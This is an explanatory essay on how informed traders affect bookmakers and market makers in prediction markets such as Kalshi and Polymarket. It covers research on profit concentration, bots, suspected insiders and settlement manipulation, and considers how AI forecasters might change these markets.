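Bookmakers face the same problem as market makers. *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders* (Shin, 1991) models a bookmaker who has no competitors and faces some gamblers who know more than he does. He protects himself by shading the odds. If a favourite is four times as likely to win as its rival, he makes a bet on it only twice as expensive, so his odds understate the favourite's chances. According to the description of Shin's model in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), the bookmaker withdraws when insiders become common enough, and there is no market.

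The share of insiders needed to close a market depends on how badly the other customers bet. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, points out that ordinary bettors in Shin's model hold beliefs unrelated to which team is better. They accept such poor odds that the bookmaker makes a good profit even when a tenth of the bets come from people who already know the result. Whelan replaced them with bettors whose estimates of a team's chances are right on average and never off by more than 6 percentage points, and gave the bookmaker costs of 2% per bet. The bookmaker could then profit only from games where the favourite's chance of winning was above 67% if insiders placed 2.5% of the money, or above 85% if they placed 5%. If insiders placed much more than that, the bookmaker lost money on every game.

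The model also covers bettors who, like an AI forecaster, don't know who will win but forecast better than the rest. Suppose some bettors know the result one time in five and otherwise guess like everybody else. If they place 25% of the money, the effect is the same as if bettors who always know the result placed 5%.

Bettors who misjudge the odds keep the market open. Whelan notes that if all ordinary bettors knew the true probability, the market would collapse even without insiders, as long as the bookmaker had any costs to cover. AI tools that help casual bettors judge the odds could therefore make a betting market more fragile, even if no AI system places a bet.

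These thresholds are probably too pessimistic for real markets, because the bookmaker in Whelan's model fixes the odds before any bets arrive. Whelan's later paper, *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (2024), explains that real bookmakers accept only small bets at first and revise their odds as they see who bets on what. Market makers on the exchange Kalshi also stay in markets with heavy informed trading and make money there, according to Bartlett and O'Hara.

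### Several AI traders instead of one

A single AI trader can reduce the profits of a human whose information is unrelated to its own. Suppose the packaging supplier is the only informed trader in the carton contract, and her knowledge of orders typically shifts its value by $3. By Kyle's formula, λ is 0.15 cents, and she earns $1,500 on average. Now the AI that reads the shipping data, but knows nothing about the orders, starts trading too. When Kyle's one-round model is extended to two traders with unrelated information, λ rises to 0.52 cents, because the market makers need protection from the AI and can't tell its trades from the supplier's. Her average profit falls to about $430.

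If several AI traders can all read the shipping data, each one wants to buy before the others push the price up. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, show that traders with the same information compete so hard that the price reflects most of it very quickly. As trading becomes continuous, the price reflects it immediately and the price impact of an order falls to zero. In the carton market, the price would jump to the value implied by the shipping data, leaving the supplier's knowledge as the only private information. λ would return to 0.15 cents and her profit to $1,500. She is therefore better off against ten identical AI traders than against one, provided she knows something they don't. If her advantage was that she could also read the shipping data, she would earn nothing from it.

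The adjustment is less smooth when informed traders are risk-averse. In Holden and Subrahmanyam's *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (1994), such traders hurry to use what they know, so price impact is high in the early rounds and low later. A human who can wait would do better to trade in the later rounds.

Competition helps less when the AI traders have different information. In *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, Back, Cao and Willard (2000) found that when traders' signals only partly overlap, the price after some point is less informative than it would be with a single informed trader. Competition among AI systems therefore brings out shared information well, but information held by only one system may not fully reach the market.

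### When the AI posts the prices

An AI system might also be the market maker. Its quotes would then reflect better information, and the human expert would be the one at risk of trading at a bad price. Glosten and Milgrom describe the extreme case, in which the market maker knows everything the traders know and more. The bid and the ask are then equal, because the market maker learns nothing from their orders. Uninformed traders get the best possible terms, and informed traders cannot profit from what they know.

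Public records don't include the supplier's orders, so an AI market maker that has read all of them still faces some adverse selection. Suppose 20 of every 100 traders are informed, each with 65% accuracy, but the only advantage 15 of them have is a better reading of public data. With human market makers, the spread is 6 cents. If an AI that reads the data at least as well takes over as market maker, those 15 lose their advantage and leave. Only 5 of the remaining 85 traders are then informed, and the spread falls to about 1.8 cents. Trading becomes cheaper for everyone who stays, including the supplier.

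Whether the supplier's knowledge still reaches the price depends on how she reads the quote. Suppose the AI starts from 50%, finds favourable evidence in public records, and quotes 69 cents to sellers and 71 to buyers. The supplier's own clue, taken alone, supports 65%. If she compares 65% with the quote, she will conclude that the contract is overpriced and sell at 69. But her clue is also favourable, and if it is independent of the AI's evidence, the two together imply a chance of about 81%. She should therefore buy at 71, for an expected gain of 10 cents. If she sells instead, she loses 12 cents on average and pushes the price in the wrong direction. To choose correctly, she has to know roughly what the AI has already taken into account. If she can't tell, the safest choice is not to trade, and then the AI never learns what she knows.

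She also earns less from any clue that the AI might pick up first. *Essays on Strategic Trading* models a market maker who receives news before other traders do. The news generally improves price discovery, but the other informed traders expect to earn less when it is more informative.

Sports betting already has market makers of this kind. Bartlett and O'Hara describe a 2004 study by the economist Steven Levitt of betting on American football, where the bookmaker's odds-makers forecast at least as well as any bettor. Levitt found no bettors who systematically beat the bookmaker, who profited from their biases. Whelan adds that most online bookmakers now use sophisticated statistical models, and that they limit the stakes of customers who keep winning or ban them. This protects the bookmaker but shuts out the people most likely to have information the models lack. "Sharp" bookmakers such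 as Pinnacle let winning customers keep betting and adjust the odds more in response to their bets. An AI market maker could adopt either policy, but only the second would keep bringing human knowledge into the price.

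## Why market makers stay when informed traders are present

According to the spread model, market makers should charge more or leave when many traders know more than they do. On Kalshi they have stayed in the markets with the most informed trading, and they earn more there than in safer ones. To find out why, Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades made between July 2021 and March 2026. They conclude that other bettors overpay by enough to cover what makers lose to informed traders. Better AI could drive those bettors out or correct their mistakes.

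### Single-name and broad-based markets

Bartlett and O'Hara compare single-name markets with broad-based markets. Single-name markets are bets on one company or person, for example on how many cars Tesla will deliver or whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl, so a few insiders may know the answer. Broad-based markets are bets on things like inflation, the S&P 500 or the price of Bitcoin, where nobody has decisive private information. The sample contains 15,516 single-name markets, with 260 million contracts traded, and 462,651 broad-based markets, with 4 billion contracts traded.

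Kalshi calls the usual contract YES. Traders can also buy NO, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, so buying NO at 60 cents is the same bet as selling YES at 40 cents.

In one single-name market, traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity members then bet on NO. The price of YES had briefly reached 95 cents before a surge of NO buying cut it to about 40. Market makers lost money to the early NO buyers but still made $29,274 on the market overall, because other takers bought 518,000 YES contracts that expired worthless.

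### Measuring informed trading

Kalshi records whether the taker in each trade bought YES or NO, so Bartlett and O'Hara could calculate the maker's gain or loss on each trade once the market had settled.

To measure price impact, the study divided each market's history into five-minute intervals. For each interval, it subtracted the number of NO contracts takers bought from the number of YES contracts they bought, then estimated how far the price moved per net contract. This is Kyle's λ, except that price moves were measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a one-cent move means more at 5 cents than at 50. λ was significantly higher in single-name markets (the t-statistic was 10.88, where about 2 is the usual threshold). Almost none of the price impact later reversed, which suggests the trades carried information.

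The outcomes provide a further check. At the average λ in single-name markets, net buying of 1,000 YES contracts moves a price of 50% to about 64% if the event later happens, but only to 51% if it doesn't.

A high λ alone doesn't prove that anyone is informed. Weather markets have the highest λ on the exchange, although nobody has inside knowledge of tomorrow's temperature in Chicago. Traders in these markets follow the same public forecasts and tend to buy at the same time, which moves the price in a thin market even when they are wrong. AI traders running similar models could create the same false impression of private knowledge.

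### How makers earn 1.91 cents a contract

The spread is much too small to protect makers from people who know the result. If a fifth of takers know it, a maker quoting around 50 cents needs a half-spread of 10 cents to break even. The average half-spread on Kalshi is about 3 cents, which is enough only if at most 6% of takers know the result. *kalshis favorite lie*, on the newsletter How Gambling Works, points out that makers also can't ban winning customers.

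A maker in the stock market tries to buy at the bid, sell at the ask and end the day with no position. This is harder in a prediction market, where informed traders all buy the same side and leave the maker holding the other. Most makers wait for the result. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, found that regular makers in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts made 91.4% of their profit at settlement and the rest from buying and selling beforehand.

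Bartlett and O'Hara therefore calculate profits as if makers held every position to settlement:

| | Single-name | Broad-based |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts on which the maker wins | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain when she wins | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss when she loses | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

A trader who sells YES at a fair price of 20 cents wins four times in five but breaks even on average, so a high win rate alone doesn't show that a maker is profitable. In the single-name column, a maker gains 16.34 cents when she wins and loses 23.13 cents when she loses, so she breaks even if she wins 23.13 / (16.34 + 23.13) = 58.6% of the time. Makers won 63.4% of the time. Winning instead of losing is worth 39.47 cents, so the extra 4.8 percentage points are worth about 1.9 cents a contract.

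Bartlett and O'Hara split the same profit differently, by comparing makers with someone who wins half the time. That person would lose 3.40 cents a contract, because her losses are larger than her gains. Makers win more than half the time, which adds 5.31 cents and leaves a profit of 1.91 cents a contract.

These profits are before fees, which since April 2025 have cost makers up to 0.44 cents a contract in some markets. Makers earned $1.18 million, about a quarter of their $4.58 million total from single-name markets, when Mark Wahlberg did not appear at the same Super Bowl. Without that money, their margin would still be at least 1.4 cents, well above the broad-based figure. Makers also made money in two-thirds of single-name markets but only half of broad-based ones, so the result doesn't depend only on that event.

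### The bettors who pay for it

Makers win so often because takers pay too much for YES. In the average single-name market, YES traded 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which such events happened. The gap was largest in the middle of the price range, where contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. In broad-based markets, the average gap was 0.2 points.

Takers who bought YES in single-name markets lost $9.9 million in total. Takers who bought NO, including the informed traders in the Bezos market, gained $5.3 million, and makers gained the remaining $4.6 million. Optimistic bettors' losses therefore paid for the gains of both better-informed traders and makers.

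YES may stay overpriced because selling it is risky. Bartlett and O'Hara tested a strategy that only sells YES. It earned twice as much per market as making a market on both sides, but its results varied more than three times as much, and the worst fifth of its markets all ended in YES. These were the markets where informed buyers were most likely to be right. A maker who also buys YES from mistaken NO bettors has some protection when the event happens. An AI trader that could tell which events were likely would face less of this risk, so it might remove overpricing that has survived human competition.

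### When order flow turns one-sided

A maker would like to know that informed traders have arrived before she loses money to them. Order flow is called toxic when it tends to come from people who know more than the maker does. Bartlett and O'Hara adapted a standard measure of toxicity, known as VPIN, which works as follows:

1. Divide a market's trades into consecutive buckets of $500.
2. In each bucket, take the difference between the money spent on YES and on NO, and divide it by the total. A bucket with $475 on one side and $25 on the other scores 0.9.
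3. Average the scores of the last 20 buckets.
4. See whether makers lose money on the next bucket.

The analysis includes only buckets with an average price between 30 and 70 cents, because near the end of a market, when the result is becoming obvious, almost everyone buys the same side whether or not they have private information.

In single-name markets, makers earned an average of $36 to $46 a bucket except when order flow was very one-sided. In the most one-sided fifth of cases, where the one-sidedness score averaged 0.90, they lost an average of $12 a bucket. When the score was above 0.94, they lost an average of $68 a bucket and lost money 59% of the time. In broad-based markets, the score had no predictive value.

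The difference arises because one-sided buying helps predict the outcome in single-name markets but not in broad-based ones. In the most one-sided fifth of single-name cases, the event happened 36% of the time when takers had mostly bought YES and 22% when they had mostly bought NO. In broad-based markets it happened 50% of the time either way. People buy YES on a Bitcoin contract because Bitcoin has just gone up, and it can easily go down again before settlement.

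A market maker who withdraws when order flow becomes one-sided protects herself from traders who probably know something, but she also makes it harder for their knowledge to reach the price. One-sided flow also seems to go with less accurate forecasts. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found larger forecasting errors in markets with more toxic flow. This is only a correlation, and events that surprise everyone may cause both the toxic flow and the errors.

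### If bettors stopped overpaying

Bartlett and O'Hara's condition for makers to stay is

spread income + overpayment by uninformed takers ≥ losses to informed takers.

Averaged over all contracts in single-name markets, YES buyers lose 4.1 cents, NO buyers gain 2.2 and makers keep 1.9. If YES buyers' average loss fell by 1.9 cents while NO buyers, who stand in for the informed traders, still gained 2.2, the makers' margin would be zero. Because only about 61% of contracts go to YES buyers, their present loss of about 6.8 cents on each YES contract would have to fall by 3.1 cents.

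One way AI could cause this is by driving optimistic bettors out. If these bettors lost more money to AI traders and AI market makers, some would presumably stop betting. Makers would break even once the bettors responsible for 46% of YES buyers' losses had left, assuming the informed traders stayed and won as much as before.

AI could also give bettors good advice. Someone who asked an AI assistant about Wahlberg might learn that he had attended three earlier Super Bowls, but also that YES tends to be overpriced in markets like this one. The advice might not have to change people's beliefs much. *Makers and Takers* (Burgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) models a related bias on Kalshi, the overpricing of unlikely events, and finds that modest disagreement and a small tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to produce it.

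Good advice would probably hurt makers less by lowering prices than by persuading bettors not to bet at all. If it lowers the price of YES by one cent, makers receive a cent less on the 61% of contracts where they sell YES, but they pay a cent less on the 39% where they buy it. The net cost is about 0.2 cents per contract.

The market wouldn't necessarily close if makers lost the margin. They could charge about two cents more per contract, if enough people were willing to pay it. But that would bring back the problem in the spread model, where each increase causes more uninformed traders to leave.

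*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) reports a simulation in which makers' profits tended to rise as markets became better informed. Prices in poorly informed markets strayed from the true value and then reversed sharply, and makers in those markets lost money when they couldn't unwind their positions fast enough. This is less of a concern for makers who hold contracts until settlement.

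The best reply to these worries is that losing bettors have kept coming. Trading in single-name markets grew from 0.3 million to more than 80 million contracts a month, and takers' choices got worse. In 2023 and most of 2024, makers won about as often as they would have if takers' choices had been unrelated to the outcomes. By early 2026 they were winning 10 to 18 percentage points more often than that, although their margin stayed between one and three cents because their losses also grew. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports a survey in which most users already knew they were behind.

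This is good evidence that professional competition alone doesn't remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the data end in March 2026, before the best AI systems roughly matched top forecasters that summer. Kalshi's public data also don't identify accounts, so Bartlett and O'Hara can't tell whether the same people keep losing or newcomers replace those who quit. If the losers are mostly newcomers, the margin could shrink when the exchange stops growing, with or without AI.

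### Who benefits when news breaks

Professional market makers can lower trading costs on an ordinary day but still help little in the minutes when information arrives. In January 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call. About three minutes in, one of the chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES rose sharply, but the rules required the exact phrase "Warner Bros". As traders realised this, they bought 210,000 NO contracts in 40 minutes, against 71,000 YES, and the price of YES fell from about 90 cents to below 40. Makers lost $85,407 during the call.

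The NO buyers needed only the public broadcast and a careful reading of the rules. An AI system could do the same for every company's call at once. If market makers expected this, they would have good reason to stop quoting during calls.

Makers on Polymarket already protect themselves in a similar way. Zang and colleagues infer that makers who stay profitable place their quotes outside the range where news is likely to move the price. They also cite evidence that makers offer much less when a five-minute market is about to close and the result is still in doubt. Anyone trading then gets a worse price or can't trade much.

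*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) simulates how the benefits of professional liquidity might be divided among traders. In the simulation, this liquidity cut the average quoted spread from 6.9 cents to 6.0. When news broke, it reduced trading costs for well-informed traders from 10.4 cents to 8.9, but costs for small, slow traders rose from 11.2 to 11.5. Dalen designed the simulation to produce uneven effects, so it shows what could happen and how to measure it, but provides little evidence about what happens on real exchanges.

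Real prices adjust slowly enough for faster traders to act on news. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that live prediction markets at first react only partly to public news and then drift in a predictable direction, even when spreads are narrow and trading is active. A trader still has to pay the spread to exploit this drift, so profit isn't guaranteed.

### Too thin for large trades

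The profits that attract makers are small by the standards of finance. The $4.58 million they earned in single-name markets came from almost 15,000 markets over several years, and the median market earned them $4.48. Kalshi said in 2025 that big institutions accounted for only about 5% of matched bids, with more than 2,000 smaller makers supplying the rest. *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that Jump Trading and Susquehanna are dabbling, but most professional market makers are holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns. Bartlett and O'Hara note that a maker often can't hedge her position by trading elsewhere.

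Trading is expensive as a result. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets and found a typical half-spread of around 2% of the price for contracts near 50 cents. For heavily traded US shares it is below 0.1%. Large orders also move the price a lot. Baird-Remba's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* (2026) reports that Risk.net's research found an unusually large price impact in contracts on financial events.

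Kalshi's 2024 election markets also suggest that thin markets forecast worse. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that Kalshi beat the leading poll-based models in the presidential race, where trading was heavy. In 24 House of Representatives contests, it did worse than the FiveThirtyEight model, with a Brier score of 0.241 against the model's 0.192 (lower is better). The House contracts opened only six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total.

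More professional money is entering prediction markets. *Institutional Access Increases in Prediction Markets* (Basar, 2026) reports that FalconX, Cantor and Phillip Capital have recently expanded access to Kalshi's contracts. But *Big investors turn to off-exchange prediction markets* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that some large investors trade event contracts privately, in deals of up to $10 million. These deals bypass the public order book, so what the investors know may reach the public price late or not at all.

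## Who profits, who loses and who moves prices on prediction markets

Kalshi's public data show how much bettors lose but not who they are. Its rival Polymarket records every trade on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which account, or wallet, made it, so researchers can track each account's profits and losses. Most accounts lose money, usually small sums, while a few hundred very active ones make much of the profit. It's less clear that the winners are better at forecasting.

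### Picking winners and getting a good price

Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, analysed 222 million trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, which summarises his paper, retail traders picked the winning side more often than automated traders (51.3% of the time versus 49.9%), but they lost money while automated traders earned $133 million.

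This can happen because profit depends on the price as well as the result. For someone who holds every contract until it settles,

average profit per contract = share of contracts that win − average price paid.

A trader's profit depends on the price she pays as well as how often she is right. A trader who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents a contract, while one who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents. Della Vedova calls picking the right side "direction" and getting a good price "execution". He found almost no relationship between the two. Among human traders, differences in one explained less than 1% of the differences in the other.

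Casual traders bought about three days before the result on average, while bots bought more than eight days before it. By the time casual traders bought, the price already reflected much of the news. The bots' earlier timing explains about 70% of their advantage, and the rest comes from earning the spread and getting better prices in other ways.

If prices are fair, early and late buyers both break even, so a bot can profit from being early only if some early prices are wrong and it takes the right side of them. It might sell overpriced contracts to optimistic bettors, as market makers do on Kalshi, or it might forecast well. Della Vedova found that no type of trader picked winners more often than market prices implied, which favours the first explanation. Still, a timing advantage could include some forecasting skill.

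### What counts as a bot

Polymarket doesn't label automated accounts, so every count of bots depends on the rule used to identify them. Della Vedova calls a wallet a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes at least 1,000 trades in total. Silverman, Popper and Patino applied this rule for Bloomberg in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, covering every wallet active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for the typical non-bot. Together the bots made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the bots lost money, however, and most of the gain went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each.

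The rule measures activity, so a person who made three trades a day by hand for the whole period would count as a bot. An AI system that researched each question for half an hour and traded a few times a week would not. ChainCatcher points out that tools such as Kreo and PolyCop let people who can't program copy other traders automatically. Some of the money that looks automated therefore belongs to ordinary users.

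A different rule for classifying accounts can reverse the result. The analytics site 0xinsider classifies them by trading frequency, time of day, reaction speed and the range of markets they trade in. In its *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, the bots won 56.0% of the time and the humans 48.6%. That sample can't be typical of Polymarket, because both groups made over $100 million and traders as a whole can't make money from one another. Still, the finding that bots are about as accurate as a coin flip may depend on which accounts a researcher includes.

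### How concentrated the profits are

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) counts profits by account, which avoids having to decide which accounts are automated. Across 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, the top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of the profits. Only about 40% of users are in profit, according to an interview with three of the researchers in Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), so this group is fewer than one user in 200. Most users who lose money lose only a few dollars, but Silverman and colleagues found more than 100,000 accounts that had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had made that much.

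The successful accounts mostly use limit orders, which wait at a stated price until somebody accepts them. The unsuccessful ones use market orders, which accept the best price on offer. So makers tend to win and takers to lose, which fits Della Vedova's account. But the spread doesn't seem large enough to explain the biggest gains. On Polymarket, a maker quoting near 50 cents typically earns only about one cent from the half-spread. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, describes an earlier version of the same research, in which the top traders' contracts turned out to be worth 8 to 15 cents more than they had paid.

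Part of that gap must be luck, because selecting the most profitable traders means selecting those whose contracts did well. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well one month were only modestly more likely to do well the next. They caution that even this may reflect which accounts stay in the sample rather than skill.

Profits were also concentrated in markets on the US midterm elections of November 2026. People traded $2.7 billion on the elections across Kalshi and Polymarket, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, which found that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the profits, about $23 million, and that more than half of all accounts lost money. The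 analysis ranks accounts by profit, so the 91% doesn't measure the share of profits that went to bots. It also can't be compared directly with the 76.5%, which is the share taken by the top 1% of winners rather than the top 1% of all accounts.

Concentrated profits aren't good evidence of skill when the betting is concentrated too. Three months before the vote, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the trading on congressional races, and ten wallets for 17%. Accounts that bet this much would take a large share of the profits even if everyone guessed at random. Results in different races also tend to move together, so one lucky guess about the national mood could have paid off in dozens of them.

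Ordinary users have lost half a billion dollars on Kalshi since the exchange opened, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), and professionals have taken most of the profits.

### Separating skill from luck

Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and three colleagues tried to identify skilled Polymarket traders using data on 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that they compared the direction of each account's trades with random trades. Roughly, the test keeps an account's trades but picks a side at random for each one, and repeats this 10,000 times. If the account's actual trades made more money than almost all of the simulations, luck is a poor explanation for its profit.

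Only about 3.1% of accounts passed as skilled, and market makers were another 0.1%. The Jerusalem Post gives several results that show how misleading raw profits can be:

- Only 12% of the biggest winners did better than the luck benchmark.
- About 60% of the winners who seemed merely lucky lost money on a separate set of events.
- Of the accounts that seemed skilled, 44% still did when the researchers tested them on separate data, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds.

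Some traders are skilled, but far fewer than the number who made money. The skilled accounts and market makers together took a little over 30% of total profits, so most of the profit went to accounts whose success could have been luck.

These two small groups accounted for most price discovery. Their orders predicted both the next price change and the final outcome, and prices were more accurate when these groups did more of the trading. They were also the first to react to news. Gomez-Cram concludes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that most traders add volume without improving accuracy, and that their losses fund the informed minority.

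This seems to contradict Della Vedova, who found that execution rather than forecasting determines who profits. But the two papers sort accounts differently. Della Vedova groups accounts by how much they trade, and a group with a few hundred skilled bots among many unskilled ones could easily have an average win rate near 50%. Gomez-Cram and his colleagues look for accounts that chose the right side given the prices they faced. Such an account doesn't need to know much about any event. If YES contracts are generally overpriced, an account that always sells them will beat its random counterparts. Its trades will also make prices more accurate, but by correcting a general bias that anyone can learn about rather than by adding a new fact, such as the packaging supplier's knowledge of the food company's orders.

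### What losing bettors contribute

If most accounts add so little information, AI traders that drove them away would deprive the market of more funding than knowledge. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that uninformed traders can push prices away from their true values, so a small market without them might even forecast better. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* provides some support for this, as markets with wider spreads had smaller forecasting errors. It attributes this to niche markets attracting specialists and few casual bettors. But specialists may prefer questions that are easier for them to forecast, so the result doesn't show what would happen if casual bettors left an ordinary market.

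In Kyle's model, though, informed traders earn less when uninformed ones leave, so their profits may no longer cover the cost of research. Suppose that 1,000 casual bettors lose $20 each, and that ten informed traders share the $20,000 equally. Each of the ten spends $1,500 on research and keeps $500. If 300 casual bettors leave, each informed trader receives only $1,400, which is less than the research costs. One of them has to quit before the others can break even, and the market then loses that trader's information, even if the 300 bettors knew nothing. An AI forecaster that spends $40 on research would still make a profit, so a trader with higher costs would quit instead.

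So far this is hypothetical, because people keep joining Polymarket and Kalshi. The Jerusalem Post reports that active accounts on Polymarket grew from about 1,600 in December 2023 to more than 519,000 two years later. Many of the newcomers may only be trying it out, since almost half of the two million wallets in the Bloomberg analysis made or lost less than $10.

### Someone who trades only once

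The finding that most accounts don't improve accuracy is based on averages, which can hide a rare but valuable clue. LeCompte says the study covered accounts with at least ten trades, so it would exclude a packaging supplier who traded once. The test also wouldn't identify her as informed if she made ten trades but had useful information for only one. Suppose she makes nine casual bets at even odds and one bet that she is certain to win. On average she would win 5.5 of the ten. Someone guessing at random wins six or more out of ten 38% of the time, so her record would look ordinary.

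Suspected insiders are the best available evidence on informed traders with no track record. Gomez-Cram and his colleagues found 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, that traded just before significant events, according to ForkLog. Digital Today reports that these accounts typically opened shortly before a single event and then stopped trading. For each dollar they traded, they moved the price 7 to 12 times as far as skilled traders did. If these accounts really had inside knowledge, they supplied some of the most valuable information.

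The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 wallets that had placed longshots, or bets on outcomes the market considers unlikely, into 556 likely insiders, 760 bots, 3,278 "whales" who bet large sums, and 7,761 small accounts. The group told the US regulator that 52% of longshots on military and defence questions had paid out, far more than would be expected if the prices were fair. Its *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that 152 suspicious wallets won more than $8 million in military markets, and that more than half of them placed their first longshot within two days of opening.

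Any search for well-timed bets will also find some lucky gamblers, and a new wallet could belong to an experienced trader who wants to hide. Trading on military secrets is a crime, so these traders are also an imperfect stand-in for the supplier, who can lawfully pass on a clue about cartons. Akey and colleagues found that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits. But a person can move a price a lot without making much money, so a list of the most profitable accounts is a poor guide to who has private knowledge.

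In the collective's report, Szakonyi and Hornsby found that likely insiders tend to bet first, and that whales and bots come in after them. The insiders earn the best return on each bet, but the whales and bots take most of the profit. Because the ledger is public, anyone can watch a suspicious wallet and copy its bets within seconds. The packaging supplier lost part of her profit this way when an AI trader noticed her buying, and AI systems that watched every wallet at once could do the same to any lawful trader with private knowledge.

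### Profit from moving the outcome

A trader can also profit by changing the result rather than forecasting it. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Suppose that just before the window ends, Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price and the contract costs 20 cents. A manipulator buys 50,000 contracts for $10,000, then buys enough Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange to push its price above the starting level when the window ends. The contracts pay $50,000. Even if she loses $5,000 when she sells the Bitcoin, she makes $35,000.

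The trading data fit this pattern. After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was nearly four times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when a small push is most likely to change the outcome. Within another ten seconds, the price reversed part of its move, which it should not have done if traders had been acting on real news.

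Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated, without looking at the contract's price or result. A side with at least a 90% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows and 34% of the time when a last-second push went against it. This difference also counts against the most innocent explanation, that market makers were trading Bitcoin to hedge, because a contract that is almost certain to win hardly changes in value with small moves in Bitcoin, so there is little to hedge.

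The ledger shows that over two months, 821 of about 243,000 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the 821 wallets by their profits, not by linking them to the Bitcoin trades, so some of their owners may just have been lucky.

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average Bitcoin price instead of the price at a single moment, and the average soon covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The 921 wallets that the same method had flagged in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during that period, and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since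 lucky winners seldom repeat their success. Trading on Binance provides stronger evidence that the change worked, because the last-second surge largely disappeared and the remaining pushes no longer made favourites lose. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation even before the change.

Earlier researchers were not very worried about manipulation of prediction markets. In one model that Dai and colleagues cite, a manipulator who pushes a contract's price in the wrong direction gives informed traders more to gain, which can make the price more accurate. That argument doesn't apply when the manipulator moves the outcome itself. Her purchases predict the result because she is about to cause it, so she would look like an informed trader in any test based on outcomes. Yet nobody learns anything about Bitcoin from her trades. In the paper's model, they make the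 Bitcoin price less informative, because other traders can't tell whether a late purchase reflects news or manipulation.

### Speed and patience rather than judgement

Most of the other known bot strategies don't depend on superior judgement either. The simplest is arbitrage, which means buying a set of contracts for less than their guaranteed payout. If YES costs 45 cents and NO costs 52, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* cites an estimate that arbitrage traders made about $40 million on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. It also describes a bot that bought short-term crypto contracts whenever their prices lagged behind those on exchanges. ChainCatcher reports that bots in sports markets react to the game while people watching live streams see it about 30 seconds late.

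These strategies keep prices consistent and up to date. A bot can profit by trading as soon as a team scores, without predicting whether the team will win. A person who trades a few seconds later may lose money to it even if she understands the event better than the bot's programmer does.

None of these studies identifies accounts run by AI forecasters, and most of the data come from before the summer of 2026, when the best AI systems roughly matched top human forecasters. Apart from profits reported by the founders of AI companies, there is little direct evidence that AI wins on these markets through better judgement. Better evidence would be a group of AI-run accounts that made money on many unrelated events by accepting other people's prices well before any news. Their profits couldn't come from earning the spread or reacting faster.

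## How faster traders reduce the reward for research

Bots that win through speed have traded in stock markets for about twenty years, so these markets offer the best evidence on how a clear and lasting machine advantage affects everyone else. High-frequency traders use computers to profit from reacting within milliseconds or less. They are a subset of algorithmic traders, who use computers to decide when and how to place orders. These traders have helped prices react to news faster. They may also have made research less worthwhile, because it pays only if the researcher can trade before others learn the same information.

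### If prices revealed everything

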